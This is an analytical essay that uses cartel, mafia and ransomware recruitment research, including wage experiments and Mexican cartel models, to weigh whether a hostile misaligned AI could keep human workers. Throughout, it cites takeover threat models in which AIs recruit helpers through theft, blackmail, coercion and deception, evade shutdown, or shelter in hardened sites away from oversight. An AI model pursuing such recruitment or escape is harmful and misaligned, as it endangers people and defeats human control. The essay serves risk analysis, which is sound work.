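# Labor recruitment by openly violent criminal organizations, and what it implies for a hostile AI that needs human workers

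## The dispute over who would work for an openly hostile AI

Drug cartels, mafias and ransomware groups (gangs that lock or steal victims' computer files and demand money for them) all need workers, and they keep finding them even though the public knows a good deal about the harm they do. Some pay well, and some recruit where legal work is scarce. Others take people by force, lure them with false job offers, or keep members through family ties and fear of what happens to deserters. Criminologists, sociologists and economists study these methods mainly so that states can try to cut off the supply of recruits.

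The same evidence bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. If such a system turned against people, it might still need them for some years to run the power stations and factories it depends on. The dispute is about what those people would do under revealed hostility, meaning that workers and the public know an employer harms or threatens people.

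Optimists argue that people would stop working for an AI once they knew it was hostile, since hardly anyone would help an enemy of humanity for wages. They conclude that the AI would lose electricity, repairs and new chips before it could manage without human help.

Their opponents reply that violent criminal organizations are openly hostile too, yet still recruit through pay, threats and lies. They argue that a hostile AI with money could get the workers it needs in the same way, even without everyone's consent.

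### Why a misaligned AI would need people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, a 2026 essay for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, defined a population of AI systems as self-sufficient if it and its machines could go on copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Until AI reaches that point, people have to maintain the power grid and the data centers. Growth also requires mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and constructing buildings and power plants to house and power the chips.

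People still do much of this work, and some of it is hard to hand over. In a blog post, the research group AI Impacts notes that human staff run the power plants and make the spare parts, and that the graphics processors that run AI systems last only about five to seven years. A few firms scattered around the world handle each step in making new ones. Much of the know-how is unwritten and engineers learn it through apprenticeship, so other organizations have found it difficult to copy. A walkout by power-station crews would therefore disrupt data centers within days or weeks, while a strike at the chip factories might take years to matter.

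People also disagree about how long AI will need human workers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debated Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics. Cotra thought AI would more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gave that less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years, and his median estimate was fifty years. Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Lee did not object, though neither had an actual count.

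They also discussed a halfway stage, in which an AI holds all the expertise and directs people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this was technically plausible a decade or more before robots could do everything. He doubted that the people would put up with it, and hoped they wouldn't. This is the simplest version of the withdrawal argument, and he offered no evidence for it. Cotra worried that once the AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough.

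### Pay, coercion and deception

Holden Karnofsky gave an early list of recruiting methods in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He wrote that AIs might win human allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, or genuine promises, such as better treatment once the AIs were in charge. These allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that the AIs could run without being shut down. Karnofsky called the sketch speculative. It relies partly on secrecy, because the authorities would have trouble spotting a headquarters that officially belonged to a human. The list therefore shows how an AI might recruit helpers before its hostility was widely known, but largely leaves open how it would recruit them afterward.

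It is simpler to sort workers by why they do the work. Paid workers know roughly what they are doing and do it for money or some other benefit, received or promised. Coerced workers obey to protect themselves or their families from harm. Deceived workers would refuse if they knew the employer or the purpose.

Money is perhaps the easiest part of recruiting people. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman said that North Korea's government already steals money around the world for revenue, and that an AI with far better hacking skills could pay people from its own thefts. Patel objected that the financial system still requires a person to open a bank account. Shulman conceded that stolen billions would not buy an army the size of a nation's. He had covert jobs in mind, including hiring criminals under false pretenses.

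Shulman also expected the AI to make offers to governments, above all to states lagging behind in AI, which might trade land and labor for technology. Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman answered that each would have to consider that another might accept first. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky's post, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that rival states might knowingly shelter AIs and cooperate with them even if the AIs did nothing to persuade them. Such a bargain would make a large difference to recruitment, because most of the workers would be taking orders from their own government and not from a machine.

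Shulman's examples of coercion include threats against the lives of individual leaders, and a pathogen whose countermeasure goes only to those who surrender. Coerced workers don't have to think well of their employer, so an AI could still coerce people after revealing its hostility, and its threats might even be more credible. But the employer has to watch such workers, who have good reason to work badly, and bad work does more harm in a chip factory than in a poppy field.

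An AI that wanted to hire people under false pretenses could already use RentAHuman, a website where AI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) hire people for physical errands. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported requests to count pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and to deliver CBD gummies for $75 an hour. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argued that an AI agent could split a crime into errands like these, so that the people doing them might not know they were taking part in a crime.

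They might not know who had hired them, either. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 job listings from the site and found that 99 had come in through software connections rather than the ordinary web page. The site's data labeled all 99 posters "human". Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that some may well have been people using software, but a worker had no reliable way to tell.

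This leaves a gap in the withdrawal argument, because a courier may know that a hostile AI exists without knowing that it ordered the parcel in his van. Such ignorance is most likely for small, separate errands. It is hard to see how a power station's crew could work for years without learning whose data center they were supplying.

### Three kinds of openly criminal employer

Nobody has observed a hostile AI recruiting, so the recruitment argument relies on comparisons with human organizations. Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of organization, which differ in what they are open about.

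Besides trafficking drugs, many cartels extort local businesses and fight rivals and the police. In Mexico, where one estimate puts total cartel membership well above 100,000, members of several cartels leave bodies in public places with signed banners and circulate videos of executions. A young man who joins knows what the organization does, even if the recruiter lied to him about the job he would do.

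Mafias, such as Cosa Nostra in Sicily and the 'Ndrangheta in Calabria, sell protection, settle disputes and punish people who refuse to pay. They make less of a display, but their rule is common knowledge where they operate. Shopkeepers know whom they owe money, and builders know whose permission they need. The membership and inner workings stay secret.

Ransomware groups attack firms, hospitals and public bodies, and many name their victims on their own websites and publish the files of those who do not pay. Some, such as the Russian-speaking group Conti, have had salaried staff. Many work through affiliates, independent hackers who use a group's software and share the ransom with it. These groups are openly criminal and harmful, but they are seldom physically violent. An attack on a hospital can hurt patients by delaying treatment, but the hacker does not see this happen. The groups' success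 in hiring is therefore good evidence that skilled people will work for a known criminal, but only weak evidence that they would work for a known killer.

None of the three organizations closely resembles a hostile AI. Their members are people with families and neighbors, and each organization lives off a society and so needs that society to survive.

### The participation condition

A simple inequality, of a kind economists use for any choice of job, helps to locate the disagreement. Count everything in dollars per year. A person joins an employer if

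*w* + *b* − *pL* − *m* > *u*

where

- *w* is the pay;
- *b* is the value to that person of other benefits, such as status, protection or belonging;
- *p* is the added chance, in a year, of serious harm from taking the job (death, injury or prison), and *L* is the loss the person attaches to that harm, so that *pL* is the expected harm;
- *m* is the moral cost, meaning the smallest sum that would make up for the wrongness of the work if it carried no danger at all;
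- *u* is the outside option, the value of the best life the person could have without the job.

A hypothetical truck driver earns $20,000 in legal work and has no better prospects, so *u* is $20,000. A criminal employer offers him $40,000, a wage premium of $20,000. He values the job's protection at $5,000. He sees a one-in-twenty chance each year of a harm he would count as a $200,000 loss, so the expected harm is $10,000, and his moral cost is $5,000. The left side is 40,000 + 5,000 − 10,000 − 5,000 = $30,000, which is more than *u*, so he joins.

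Suppose he learns that the employer kills people, and this raises his moral cost to $20,000. The job's net value to him falls to $15,000 and he leaves, as the withdrawal argument predicts. The employer can win him back by raising his pay to $50,000, which raises the net value to $25,000. He would also stay at the old pay if he lost his legal job and could earn only $10,000 elsewhere. A threat, like a lost job, makes refusing worth less to him. If refusing carries a one-in-ten chance of a harm he counts as a $100,000 loss, its value falls by $10,000. Distrust has the opposite effect because it makes the job worth less. If he thinks he has only an even chance of receiving the $50,000, the job's net value falls to zero.

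The inequality applies to each person separately, so a hostile AI that needs a thousand workers can look for the thousand with the lowest moral cost or the worst prospects, and the average citizen's feelings hardly matter. The term *pL* includes only the harm that taking the job adds. If the AI endangers a driver whether or not he drives for it, that danger appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, however large it is. Everyone might be safer if all drivers refused, but one driver's refusal would change almost nothing.

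### Where the two views part

Both sides can accept the inequality and still disagree about nearly every quantity in it. They can disagree about how much extra violent employers have to pay, and whether money can overcome the strong moral objection to helping an enemy of humanity. They can also disagree about how much workers' alternatives matter, because cartels may owe their recruits more to poverty than to anything they offer. If so, their success is little evidence that engineers and electricians with good legal jobs would work for a hostile AI.

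Fear and loyalty affect whether members stay as well as whether they join. Once someone has joined, leaving may be the most dangerous option. Those who think a hostile AI could recruit workers argue that this is how an employer can be widely hated and still fully staffed. Those who expect workers to withdraw their labor can answer that mafias also hold members through kinship and shared honor, which an AI would lack, and that fear without loyalty tends to produce informers.

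Skill and scale are harder to infer from the inequality, because they concern which people an employer needs and how many. A lithography engineer is hard to replace, unlike a lookout or courier. AI Impacts judged in a post that enslaving or persuading everyone with the relevant skills would be significantly harder for an AI than winning over a smaller, less scattered group. A commenter replied that the post overstated such difficulties because its author had not tried to solve them from the AI's position.

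Recruits would also have less reason to trust a hostile AI than to trust a cartel. A cartel that cheats its gunmen this year will have trouble hiring next year, so its recruits have some reason to expect their pay. An AI on the way to self-sufficiency will eventually need no recruits at all, and anyone it tried to hire could work that out.

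## The case that workers leave once hostility is known

The participation condition supports a much stronger case than Lee's hope that people would refuse to take a machine's orders through an earpiece, because revealed hostility would shift nearly every term in the condition against the employer. The case requires that hostility make the job worth less to workers, that other employers want to hire them, and that too few qualified workers remain at any wage the AI could pay. It doesn't require workers to be especially good people.

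### How hostility raises the price of labor

The first reason workers might leave is moral. A technician who repairs the cooling system of an AI's data center does nothing wrong as long as the AI seems harmless, but once it has killed people, the same repair helps it kill more. Some people would refuse to do that at any wage.

Workers would also face more legal risk. A government under attack would probably treat work for the attacker as a serious crime, and it could easily find people working at power stations and data centers. Prosecutors could offer leniency to workers who cooperate, as Italy has done with the mafia defectors known as pentiti.

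Workers would also face stigma, which lowers *b*, the job's other benefits. A cartel's driver may have neighbors who admire the cartel or depend on it, but someone who worked for an enemy of the human race could expect trouble from his family, friends and later employers. Even career criminals care which side their employer takes. The ransomware group Conti broke up in 2022, within months of publicly backing Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

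Legal employers and governments would compete with the AI for workers. Turbine operators and chip engineers mostly have jobs already, and a government fighting an AI would want them for its own power grid and factories. It could pay them bonuses, move their families somewhere safe, or promise not to prosecute those who quit working for the AI by a certain date. All of this would raise *u*, the outside option, for the workers the AI needs most.

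Doubt about being paid makes each of these costs more expensive to offset. Let *q* be the chance, in the worker's eyes, that the employer will pay what it promised. He then joins only if

*w* > (*u* + *pL* + *m* − *b*) / *q*

A hypothetical engineer earns $90,000 in legal work. He sees a one-in-five chance each year of a prison term that he counts as a $300,000 loss, so his expected harm is $60,000. His moral cost is $50,000, and he would pay $10,000 to avoid the stigma, which makes *b* negative. If he fully trusted the AI to pay him, he would want more than $210,000. If he thinks he has an even chance of being paid, he wants more than $420,000. A government bonus of $30,000 for staying in his legal job raises that to $480,000, because at even odds the AI has to offer two dollars to match each dollar the government adds.

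The premise about governments is probably the weakest of these, since a government might be the AI's partner instead of a rival bidder. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* describes how states racing each other for AI would build hardened research sites with their own power supply, and staff them with isolated people who might put the nation's interests far above humanity's. Those sites could later shelter a misaligned AI, and there might be no clear moment when protecting the technology from spies became protecting the AI from oversight. Employees there would face little legal risk or stigma.

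### What people charge for work they think is wrong

Economists have studied a milder version of the problem for decades. Robert Frank's 1996 paper *What price the moral high ground?* describes two hypothetical copywriting jobs that are alike except that one promotes a charity and the other a product known to cause serious health problems. At equal pay, the charity would have too many applicants and the other employer too few, so the other employer has to pay a premium. The size of that premium measures how much workers care about the difference.

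Frank also drew on an older survey in which executives described how a bad reputation hurt recruiting, sometimes long after the misconduct. One railroad executive complained, "We still have people around who remember the old robber barons". An electrical industry executive reported that students questioned recruiters closely after a price-fixing scandal. Frank pointed out that we can't tell from such remarks how much pay people would give up to work for a more ethical employer.

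His own study tried to measure it among college graduates. In *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, a review of this research for IZA World of Labor, the economist Karine Nyborg describes a version published in 2004. It combined a survey of Cornell University graduates' salaries with their courses and grades, and with separate ratings of how socially responsible their jobs and employers seemed. Graduates in the more responsible jobs earned substantially less than others of the same sex with similar academic records, and the gap was about as large for women as for men. Norwegian register data on more than 100,000 full-time employees also showed lower pay at firms with a responsible reputation, but the effect came almost entirely from men.

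Workers may accept lower pay from responsible employers partly out of self-interest. Fortune (2016) reported on an experiment by the researcher Vanessa Burbano in which job candidates who read about an employer's social responsibility asked for 44% less pay for the same job. To her surprise, selfish candidates cared about it as much as altruistic ones. She attributed this largely to a belief that responsible companies treat their own staff better. The same reasoning supports the withdrawal argument, because it suggests that even a person with no scruples might avoid an employer that harms outsiders, for fear of being harmed too.

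These studies mostly compare admirable employers with ordinary ones, and people who like good work may not mind bad work very much. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) studied immoral work directly in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*. Their model uses a simpler participation condition, in which the moral cost of a job equals its perceived immorality multiplied by how much the worker minds doing immoral work.

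The three economists began with wages in Switzerland between 2010 and 2016. They asked 177 students to rate how moral or immoral they found 20 industries, including tobacco, weapons, gambling and banking, and compared the ratings with the hourly pay of about 32,600 employees. Pay was 14.8% higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality, after adjusting for differences such as age, experience and managerial duties. Because the economists had picked those industries themselves, they repeated the exercise with 50 industries chosen by assistants who did not know the study's purpose. The premium was then 7.4% with students' ratings and 9.1% with ratings from a broadly representative sample of 303 people. Other unpleasant features of these industries could still account for some of the premium.

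### Two labor markets in Zurich

To isolate the moral element, Schneider and colleagues set up an artificial labor market with 240 participants. Each person first played a game in which lying about a die roll earned them more but could cost another player money and reduce a donation for children's malaria treatment. Sixty-six people lied for their own gain, and nearly all of the other 174 told the truth every time.

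The participants then competed for work in groups of six over 15 rounds, with a computer playing the employers. In each round, they either stated the lowest wage they would accept, up to 50 francs (a franc was worth about a dollar), or stayed out. The job was to advise an outsider choosing among ten options. Workers in some groups recommended a good option, while those in the others had to recommend the one bad option and write that it was the best. The bad advice was likely to lose the outsider money and leave the charity able to treat one fewer child. After every round, everyone saw photographs of the workers next to their employment records.

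Almost nobody ever turned down the honest job. When the job was dishonest, people who had lied in the dice game offered to work 90.6% of the time, and the others 61.6%. More than a fifth of the others never offered, even for 50 francs a round. The honest job's wage drifted toward 2.90 francs, while the dishonest job paid an average of 2.58 francs more. This wage gap grew over the rounds, even though people who refused could see what those who accepted were earning. Employers filled fewer than four dishonest jobs a round on average, while the markets for honest work converged toward six.

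A person who refused in this experiment might have been trying to protect the charity. The second experiment, with 354 participants, removed that motive. Workers in the immoral version had to spread a false statement about gun deaths and shift money from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, which most participants disliked. Every round had four jobs, and computer-controlled workers took any that people left open, so refusing could not reduce the harm. A person who took the job could reduce it by choosing, at a small cost to himself, to move less money.

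Some people still refused the immoral job. Those who had been honest in the dice game offered to do it 79.4% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the rest, and asked for higher pay when they did. Over the last five rounds the job paid 0.95 francs, 1.59 times as much as a mirror-image job that moved money toward gun safety. One person gave up the earnings and left the room, knowing this would not change the donations.

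One driver's refusal would barely weaken a hostile AI, but many of the Zurich participants evidently disliked taking any part in bad work, whether or not refusing would make a difference. The same experiment found no difference in pay between the good job and a neutral one, which suggests that dislike of bad work affects wages more than attraction to good work does. If so, the studies of responsible employers probably understate the premium that a hateful employer would have to pay.

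### The people who mind least

The main difficulty for the withdrawal argument is that employers in both experiments still found workers. In the first, employers who paid roughly double found more than half the workers they wanted, and in the second, less than one franc was enough to fill most of the positions. People who had lied for gain were more likely than the others to hold the immoral job, by 27 percentage points in the first experiment and 21 in the second. Schneider and colleagues call this sorting. When scrupulous people leave, wages rise, and the higher wages go to the people who were least reluctant to take the job.

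The pattern looks similar outside the laboratory. A few days before the first experiment, and before anyone had mentioned morality to them, participants rated their willingness to work in 20 industries and at 26 well-known companies. Those who later lied in the dice game were more willing than the others to join the firms and industries that other people considered immoral. Tobacco companies tell shareholders that their image makes recruiting difficult, yet they remain in business.

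An employer that hires this way may get worse workers. Nyborg describes an experiment in which people chose between groups that paid each member an extra 50 kroner (about seven euros) and groups that gave a similar sum to the Red Cross for each member. Members of the charitable groups contributed more to their common pot and kept doing so. In the groups that attracted people who wanted the cash, cooperation soon broke down. IZA World of Labor's review adds that this matters mainly where a manager can't easily observe performance. A hostile AI with cameras might watch a warehouse crew closely enough, but it would have more trouble judging whether an engineer had done her best to find a fault.

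Workers might also take the money and soften the harm. In the gun experiment, people in the immoral job gave up part of their pay to reduce the damage about a third of the time, twice as often as people in the good job gave up pay to increase the benefit. Schneider and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They cautiously suggest that the higher wage made generosity easier to afford, or that people were repairing their self-image. The experiment's rules allowed this choice, but a hostile AI would treat it as sabotage and try to prevent it.

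### From a disliked industry to an employer that kills

The harms in these studies were tiny or indirect. A malaria treatment cost the charity about one franc, and the dishonest advice reached a real person only a quarter of the time. Tobacco and weapons firms contribute to deaths, but legally and at a distance, and people can give respectable reasons for working there, such as that smokers choose to smoke or that weapons can defend a country. Nobody in the Swiss data worked for an organization that was trying to kill the employee's neighbors.

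The wage figures therefore can't be extrapolated very far. If the largest Swiss estimate held at every level of immorality, an employer five standard deviations worse than average would need to pay only about twice the normal wage, which is hard to believe of an employer that kills. The experiments give a reason to doubt that the estimate holds at that extreme. A good number of people refused outright over a small harm, and presumably many more would refuse over a much greater one, though how many is unknown. It is also unclear whether the people who took the dishonest job would take a murderous one.

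The wide variation in what people will refuse probably does carry over. Suppose a region has 1,000 qualified turbine operators and a hostile AI needs 100 of them. If 85% refuse at any price, 150 remain, and the AI can staff its plants by paying a premium. If 95% refuse, only 50 remain, and no wage will fill the other jobs, at least until the AI can train or import more operators. Public disgust would look much the same in both cases. Samples of a few hundred students can show that many people refuse, but not whether the share who would work for a killer is 15%, 5% or far less.

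## The case that violent employers keep finding workers

The Zurich experiments could not show what share of people would work for a killer, but a study of Mexican cartels gives a rough idea of how many do. *Why Locking Up Cartel Members Does not Work* (Prieto-Curiel, 2025) estimates that 1.1% of the 1.35 million men born in Mexico in 1990 will join a drug cartel at some point. It also estimates that 41% of those recruits will die by violence and another 34% will go to prison. Even so, the cartels seem to find enough young men each year.

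The recruitment argument is that if cartels stay staffed despite arrests and killings, a hostile AI might recruit as well as they do, and perhaps more easily, since it could talk to far more potential recruits at once. This argument depends on cartels replacing heavy losses so reliably that another violent employer could expect to do the same.

The best evidence that violent employers keep finding workers is a mathematical model of cartel membership by Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, published in *Science* in 2023 as *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*. Prieto-Curiel, who had once worked for Mexico City's police, explained the model's origin to Zissis in a 2026 podcast episode, *The Math Behind Cartel Recruitment in Mexico*. One Mexican president after another had explained murders as cartels settling scores. He reasoned that if they were right, a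 city with 100 criminals should soon have 90, then 80, and the killing should die down. The killing got worse, so he inferred that new members were replacing the dead.

### An equation for the size of a cartel

The model follows the number of members in each of 150 cartels, week by week. For a cartel labeled *i*, with *Cᵢ* members, the rate of change in membership is

*dCᵢ/dt* = *ρCᵢ* − *ηCᵢ/C* − *θCᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *CⱼSᵢⱼ* − *ωCᵢ²*

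where *C* is the membership of all cartels together and the sum Σ runs over every other cartel *j*. The four terms are

- *ρCᵢ*, recruitment. A cartel gains new members in proportion to the members it already has, at a little over two a week for every 1,000.
- *ηCᵢ/C*, arrests. The state can arrest only so many cartel members, about 110 a week in total, and each cartel loses a share that matches its size. The more members there are, the safer each one is from the police.
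- *θCᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *CⱼSᵢⱼ*, killings between cartels. Losses depend on the sizes of both sides multiplied together, so two large, evenly matched enemies do the most damage. *Sᵢⱼ* is the strength of the conflict. It rises with the number of Mexican states where the two cartels fight and falls with the number of allies that cartel *i* has.
- *ωCᵢ²*, saturation. Members drop out, quarrel or break away, and this happens disproportionately in big organizations. The term hardly affects a small gang.

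Prieto-Curiel told Zissis that the equation makes recruitment proportional to a cartel's size because members bring in their friends, relatives and neighbors. Acapulco has many cartel members, who keep recruiting more, while Mérida, a city of similar size, has almost none to recruit others. The equation has no separate terms for pay, poverty or fear. A single number, *ρ*, covers everything that makes people join, and it is the same for every cartel throughout the decade.

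### Working backward from the dead

Nobody has a census of cartel members, so Prieto-Curiel and colleagues inferred the size of the cartels from their losses. They used government figures on murders, missing people and new prisoners from 2012 to 2021. They also used a list of cartels active in 2020, with their alliances and rivalries, which a Mexican government science agency had compiled from newspapers and blogs about the drug trade.

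Most murder victims and prisoners in Mexico have nothing to do with cartels, so the researchers assumed that cartel members made up 10% of the dead and missing and 5% of the new prisoners, or roughly 50,000 deaths and 55,000 arrests over the decade. They looked for the starting membership and the rates that best reproduced those losses. They reasoned that cartels could sustain so many deaths for so long only if they had many members and kept adding more.

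The best fit put cartel membership at 115,000 in 2012 and 175,000 in 2022. When the researchers varied the assumed deaths between 40,000 and 60,000 and the assumed arrests between 45,000 and 65,000, the 2022 total ranged from 160,000 to 185,000. Even with 160,000 members, the cartels together would be one of the largest employers in the country.

In a commentary printed with the paper, drug-policy researchers Caulkins, Kilmer and Reuter (2023) added up the decade's changes in cartel membership. The cartels started with 115,000 members, lost 110,000 for all reasons combined, and recruited 170,000, which left them with 175,000. With the same losses and no recruits, they would have had about 5,000 members by 2022.

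Recruitment in the model reaches 350 to 370 people a week. The lower figure amounts to 18,200 a year, or about one new recruit for every ten members. The paper says cartels need this many recruits to avoid collapse, but its yearly figures suggest a lower threshold. In 2021 the cartels recruited 19,300 people, lost 6,500 to fighting and 5,700 to arrest, and finished the year about 7,000 larger. About 12,200 recruits, or 235 a week, would have kept their size constant.

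According to the preprint, 18% of the 285,000 people who belonged to a cartel at some time in the decade were dead by 2022, and 20% were in prison. *Curbing the violence by Mexican cartels*, a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where Prieto-Curiel works, gives 17% and 20%. These shares are much lower than those for men born in 1990 because they include people who had joined only recently. The 2025 study follows recruits to the end of their careers, and only a quarter retire without being killed or jailed.

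### One young man in a thousand

The 2025 study puts cartel membership at 183,000 and the year's recruits at about 20,500. Prieto-Curiel assumes that cartels recruit men between the ages of 15 and 35. Mexico had 1.35 million boys born in 1990 and about 0.9 million born in 2024, so twenty birth years include somewhat more than 20 million men. The cartels therefore recruit around one young man in a thousand each year. Because each man stays in that age range for twenty years, more than 1% of the men born in a given year are eventually recruited.

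That total is rising. In the model, about 15,400 men born in 1990 join a cartel, compared with 20,600 born in 2000. Even if the younger group had as many men as the older one, 20,600 would be 1.5% of it.

These small percentages are enough for cartels, which can recruit from the whole male population because most of their jobs require little training. But a region with 1,000 turbine operators would supply only about eleven at the 1990 rate, and the hostile AI in the earlier example needed 100.

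The 1.1% also doesn't measure how many men would be willing to join. Cartels stop hiring when they have enough people, so more men might have joined for the same pay, and still more for higher pay. But some men joined because the cartel abducted or threatened them. The share of willing men could be several times higher than 1.1%, or somewhat lower.

### Halving recruitment or doubling arrests

Prieto-Curiel and colleagues also ran the model forward to compare two policies. One doubles the number of arrests, and the other cuts recruitment by half, for example by giving young men better opportunities. Compared with 2022, they forecast these changes by 2027:

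| Policy | Weekly cartel deaths | Cartel members |
|---|---|---|
| No change | +40% | +26% |
| Twice as many arrests | +8% | +6% |
| Half as much recruitment | −25% | −11% |

Much of the difference comes from how many people each policy would affect. Doubling arrests in 2021 would have removed another 5,700 people, while halving recruitment would have kept out about 9,600. A man who never joins also never brings in his friends or fights other cartels. Even with no recruitment, deaths would take three years to fall to their 2012 level, because the cartels would still have so many members.

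In the model, a cartel needs a minimum level of recruitment to survive, and this threshold makes policing look even less promising. In a simplified version with one cartel, if recruitment is 10% above the minimum, arrests have to rise by 21% to destroy the cartel. In general, if recruitment is a fraction ε above the minimum, arrests have to grow by a factor of (1 + ε)². An employer that gets slightly better at hiring can therefore withstand a percentage increase in arrests about twice as large.

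Caulkins and colleagues object that the forecast holds *ρ* at whatever value the researchers choose. Cartel leaders are managers, and if the government made cartel work less attractive, they could respond to the shortage of recruits by raising pay. Americans spent about $150 billion on illegal drugs in 2016, so a 1% rise in retail prices would bring in $1.5 billion, or more than $8,500 for each of 175,000 cartel members. That is almost as much as Mexico's yearly economic output per person.

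Cartels could also get by with fewer workers. Between 2013 and 2018, Chinese producers shipped fentanyl to the United States largely by mail and parcel services, which presumably took very few people. The three commentators knew of no case in which a general shortage of workers had kept criminals out of a very profitable drug market, but they did know of shortages in skilled jobs. After the authorities shut down some major producers of LSD around 2000, too few chemists could make it in large quantities.

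This criticism weakens the forecast but strengthens the recruitment argument. If cartels decide how many people to hire, then a government that tries to cut off their supply of recruits is competing with a wealthy employer. A rich hostile AI could compete for workers in the same way. The case of the LSD chemists suggests that money may not be enough where the necessary skill is rare.

*Reducing Cartel Violence* (Prieto-Curiel, Grass and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of the criticism. In its model, people who are free to refuse a cartel's offer weigh the pay against legal wages, government benefits and the danger of death or prison. Others are forced to join, whatever the cartel pays. This is close to the participation condition, but without a separate term for moral cost. If government benefits improve, cartels can keep attracting recruits by raising their pay, but this uses up revenue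 and makes the most profitable cartel size smaller.

The researchers applied the model to Mexico's two largest cartels. If the government moved all the social spending in the model into security, recruitment would rise by 26%. Moving all the security spending into social programs would end arrests and cut recruitment by only about 6%. With no limit on the budget, the best plan begins with about seven times the current spending on security and triples the average social benefit to about $2,600 a year. Recruitment then falls by 40%, but reducing the harm the cartels do by 90% takes about 14 years.

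So a state can make it harder for a violent employer to hire, but doing so is slow and very expensive. A government at war with a hostile AI might well spend more than Mexico does, but it might not have 14 years.

### How firm the numbers are

The mathematician Rojas (2023) argued in a published comment, *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, that the data cannot determine how many members the cartels have. Leaving aside saturation, which is small, cartels of constant size must recruit as many people as they lose. Their losses therefore determine the number of recruits, *ρC*, but not the recruitment rate *ρ* or the membership *C* separately. A thousand recruits could be 1% of 100,000 members or 2% of 50,000. Rising deaths and arrests could likewise mean that the cartels had grown, or that they had stayed the same size and replaced people faster.

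Rojas considered the starting figure of 115,000 a guess that makes the simulation possible. He was equally doubtful about the other inputs. The estimated strength of each conflict depends on patchy reports from a single year, although alliances change quickly. The initial sizes follow an assumed pattern in which the second cartel is half as big as the first, the third is a third as big, and so on. By 2022 the simulated cartels no longer fit the pattern, and Rojas asked why they should have fitted it in 2012.

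Caulkins and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the assumed shares of deaths and arrests. If cartel members made up 20% of the dead and 10% of the prisoners, both twice what the researchers assumed, every cartel could be twice as large, with the rates for killing and saturation cut in half, and the equation would be the same. The published range of 160,000 to 185,000 reflects fairly small changes to those shares, so it understates the uncertainty about how many people work for cartels.

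The commentary also questioned the model's estimate that cartel employment rose by half, because legal cannabis in the United States and the switch from heroin to fentanyl should have reduced the number of Mexican workers the drug trade needed. Cartels may have moved into extortion and other work that takes more people. They may also have hired more gunmen because the violence was getting worse, which would reverse the model's assumption that more members cause more deaths.

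There are few outside checks on the model's estimates. According to Reuters' *Mexican president refutes DEA estimates of cartel strength* (2023), the head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration told Congress that the Sinaloa and Jalisco New Generation cartels had more than 45,000 members, associates, facilitators and brokers in about 100 countries. The model's estimate for the same two cartels is about 46,600. The figures agree less than they appear to, because the agency counted associates worldwide. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador dismissed the agency's figure. Mexico News Daily reported that he also dismissed the model's, without conclusive evidence against it.

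The 2025 papers do not settle the matter, because both start from the 2023 membership estimate. One gives the two largest cartels about 25,000 members each, although the earlier paper had Jalisco far ahead of Sinaloa. The other finds that the ages of people who die or go to prison in its model closely match official records. That is a useful check on the ages of cartel members, but Prieto-Curiel says it cannot test their number. He told Zissis, "Data to validate this will never exist." He infers the recruitment rate by reasoning that the cartels would have collapsed with fewer than about 350 recruits a week, and that with more there would have been more violence.

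The recruitment argument depends on the cartels having lost thousands of people a year for a decade and survived. Most of the disputed figures don't affect it, including whether the cartels have 100,000 members or 250,000 and whether they have grown. Rojas accepts that cartels must replace their losses to stay the same size. If about 12,000 members a year die or go to prison, roughly that many have to join, whatever the total. A smaller total would make this recruitment more striking, because each recruit would be taking a bigger risk.

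What the members do matters more. The Independent reported that the study counted everyone from peasants who grow opium to the leaders who organize smuggling. Growing poppies is much closer to ordinary farm work than guarding a drug laboratory. If many recruits do jobs of this kind, the total is weaker evidence of how many people will kill for a living, and perhaps stronger evidence of how many will do ordinary work for people who kill. A hostile AI that needed electricians would mostly be looking for the second group.

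### Failures that leave no trace

The evidence so far comes from criminal groups that lasted long enough for someone to study them. If 300 gangs form in the same year, and the half that can't hire enough people break up or join others within ten years, a researcher who then lists the active gangs will find 150, all of which recruited successfully. The researcher may conclude that gangs hardly ever run short of workers, even though half of the original 300 did. This error, judging a whole group by its surviving members, is called survivorship bias.

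The 150 cartels in the model come from a list of this kind. The agency identified them in 2020, and Prieto-Curiel and colleagues started their simulation in 2012 with the same 150, so a cartel that ran out of gunmen in 2015 could not be among them. This may not distort the national totals much, because the researchers fitted them to deaths and arrests across the whole country. But nobody can use the list to work out how often cartels fail.

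To measure reliability, a study would have to follow every group founded in a given year and count how many were still active five or ten years later. The cartel studies don't do this. The 2023 data cover a single year, and the 2025 study of prison treats all the cartels as one organization, which would fail only if every cartel did.

Some evidence suggests that many cartels are young or short-lived. Caulkins and colleagues note that before 2007, Mexico's ruling party had corrupt understandings with a small number of cartel leaders. If that describes the whole trade, most of the 150 groups active in 2020 were less than 14 years old. Some may simply be older local gangs that nobody had counted as cartels. Large organizations can also break up or collapse. The Sinaloa Cartel split after July 2024, and Colombia's Medellín cartel lasted less than two decades and did not survive the killing of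 its leader, Pablo Escobar, in 1993. The Sicilian Mafia, though, dates from the nineteenth century.

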